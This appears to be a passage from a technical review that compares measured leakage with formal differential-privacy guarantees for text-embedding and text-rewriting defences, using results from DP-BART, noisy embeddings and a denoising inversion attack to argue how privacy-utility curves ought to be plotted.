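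DP-BART shows why leakage makes a better axis than ε. When its stated ε rose from 1,000 to 2,500, both measured leakage and F1 fell, although a higher ε means less noise and should have raised them. Li and colleagues found that its decoder was falling back on generic, memorised text. The result looks wrong when F1 is plotted against ε, but plotting F1 against leakage shows an ordinary trade-off in which the setting that leaks less also has the lower F1.

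This scale also has limits, because the measured ε depends on how similar the two candidate texts are and on what the attacker sees. When Li and colleagues varied the similarity, the mechanisms' ranking stayed the same. But when they gave the attacker DP-BART's noisy internal embedding instead of the rewritten text, the attack came close to the maximum score. A low leakage score for rewritten text is therefore not evidence that the embedding used to produce it is safe to store.

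### A curve holds only for the attacker tested

*Denoising-Aware Inversion*, from August 2026, shows how far a better attack can shift a privacy-utility curve. Its attack first estimates the original embedding from the noisy one, then reconstructs the text from that estimate. It can separate out some of the noise because embeddings of real text occupy only a small part of the available space.

The table shows recovery from embeddings with Gaussian noise of strength 0.01 on each coordinate. The older attack is vec2text.

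| Attack | GTR: BLEU | GTR: Rouge-L | GTE: BLEU | GTE: Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older attack, trained without noise | 13.5 | 50.1 | 8.5 | 32.7 |
| Older attack, trained on noisy embeddings | 19.2 | 56.6 | 12.5 | 40.4 |
| Denoising attack | 48.8 | 77.9 | 31.5 | 63.2 |
| Older attack on embeddings without noise | 62.5 | 87.0 | 43.9 | 75.7 |

On GTR, the noise appeared to cut BLEU to less than a quarter of its undefended value, but the denoising attack restores it to 78%. Retraining the older attack on defended embeddings improved it little, so retraining a known attack isn't always a strong enough test of a defence.

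These results weaken the case for light noise, which was that it hardly lowered F1. They don't show what happens at λ = 0.05, where sentiment classifiers kept most of their F1 and Chen and colleagues' attack lost most of its lead. The denoising attack was tested only with noise up to 0.02, where its BLEU on GTR was 39.7.

Even the noise strengths aren't directly comparable. The noisy GTR embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.918 with the clean ones, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.016 for embeddings of length 1. The strongest noise tested would then be a λ of about 0.03 on Chen and colleagues' scale.

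The attackers also had very different resources. The denoising attack trained on up to seven million texts and could ask the defended system to embed any text it chose. Chen and colleagues' attacker had about a thousand leaked pairs. An owner whose system is open to the public should plan for the first attacker. If outsiders can't query the system, the second may be more realistic. A curve measured against one attacker doesn't show how well a defence works against the other.

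### Formal guarantees and measured leakage

The main argument for formal guarantees is that they also hold against future attacks. Measured leakage can rise with a better attack even when the defence stays the same, as *Denoising-Aware Inversion* showed for a widely used defence. This difference matters a lot for stored embeddings, because a company can add more noise to future embeddings but not to stolen copies.

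Defences without guarantees also do poorly in stricter tests. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) examined five of them with membership-inference attacks adapted to each. A well-tuned DP-SGD baseline gave better privacy than all five at similar utility. These defences protect training data, not embeddings, but many embedding studies have the same weaknesses as the earlier evaluations of these defences. They use attacks that ignore the defence and scores that average over everyone.

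Averages can hide severe leaks. Suppose an attack recovers two of 200 film reviews word for word and scores at chance on the rest. The average Rouge-L rises from the chance score of 6.57 to about 7.5, which is easy to mistake for random variation. Differential privacy's bound applies to every input, including those two reviews.

The argument for measuring leakage is that a valid guarantee often rules out very little at the values of ε where classifiers still perform well. The guarantee also can't rank two defences with such large budgets, even if one leaks far more in practice. DP-BART's stated ε of 1,000 would suggest that it offers almost no privacy, but its output had almost no measured leakage.

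Formal guarantees can also be wrong, as DPNR's was, and an attack can expose such errors. If an attacker tells two equally likely texts apart 90% of the time, the local ε is at least 2.2, so a claim of ε = 1 must be false.

An attack gives a lower bound on the true leak, and a valid ε gives an upper bound that holds for any attacker. When the two bounds are close, the owner knows fairly well how much protection the defence gives. With Gaussian noise of λ = 0.05 they are far apart, because the attack recovered little but the formal ε is about 970. A better attack could recover an amount anywhere between them.

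A useful plot therefore puts measured leakage on the horizontal axis and labels each point with its ε, δ, distance and unit of protection. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) similarly wanted a privacy label to include the unit of protection, the mechanism and the results of empirical tests as well as ε.
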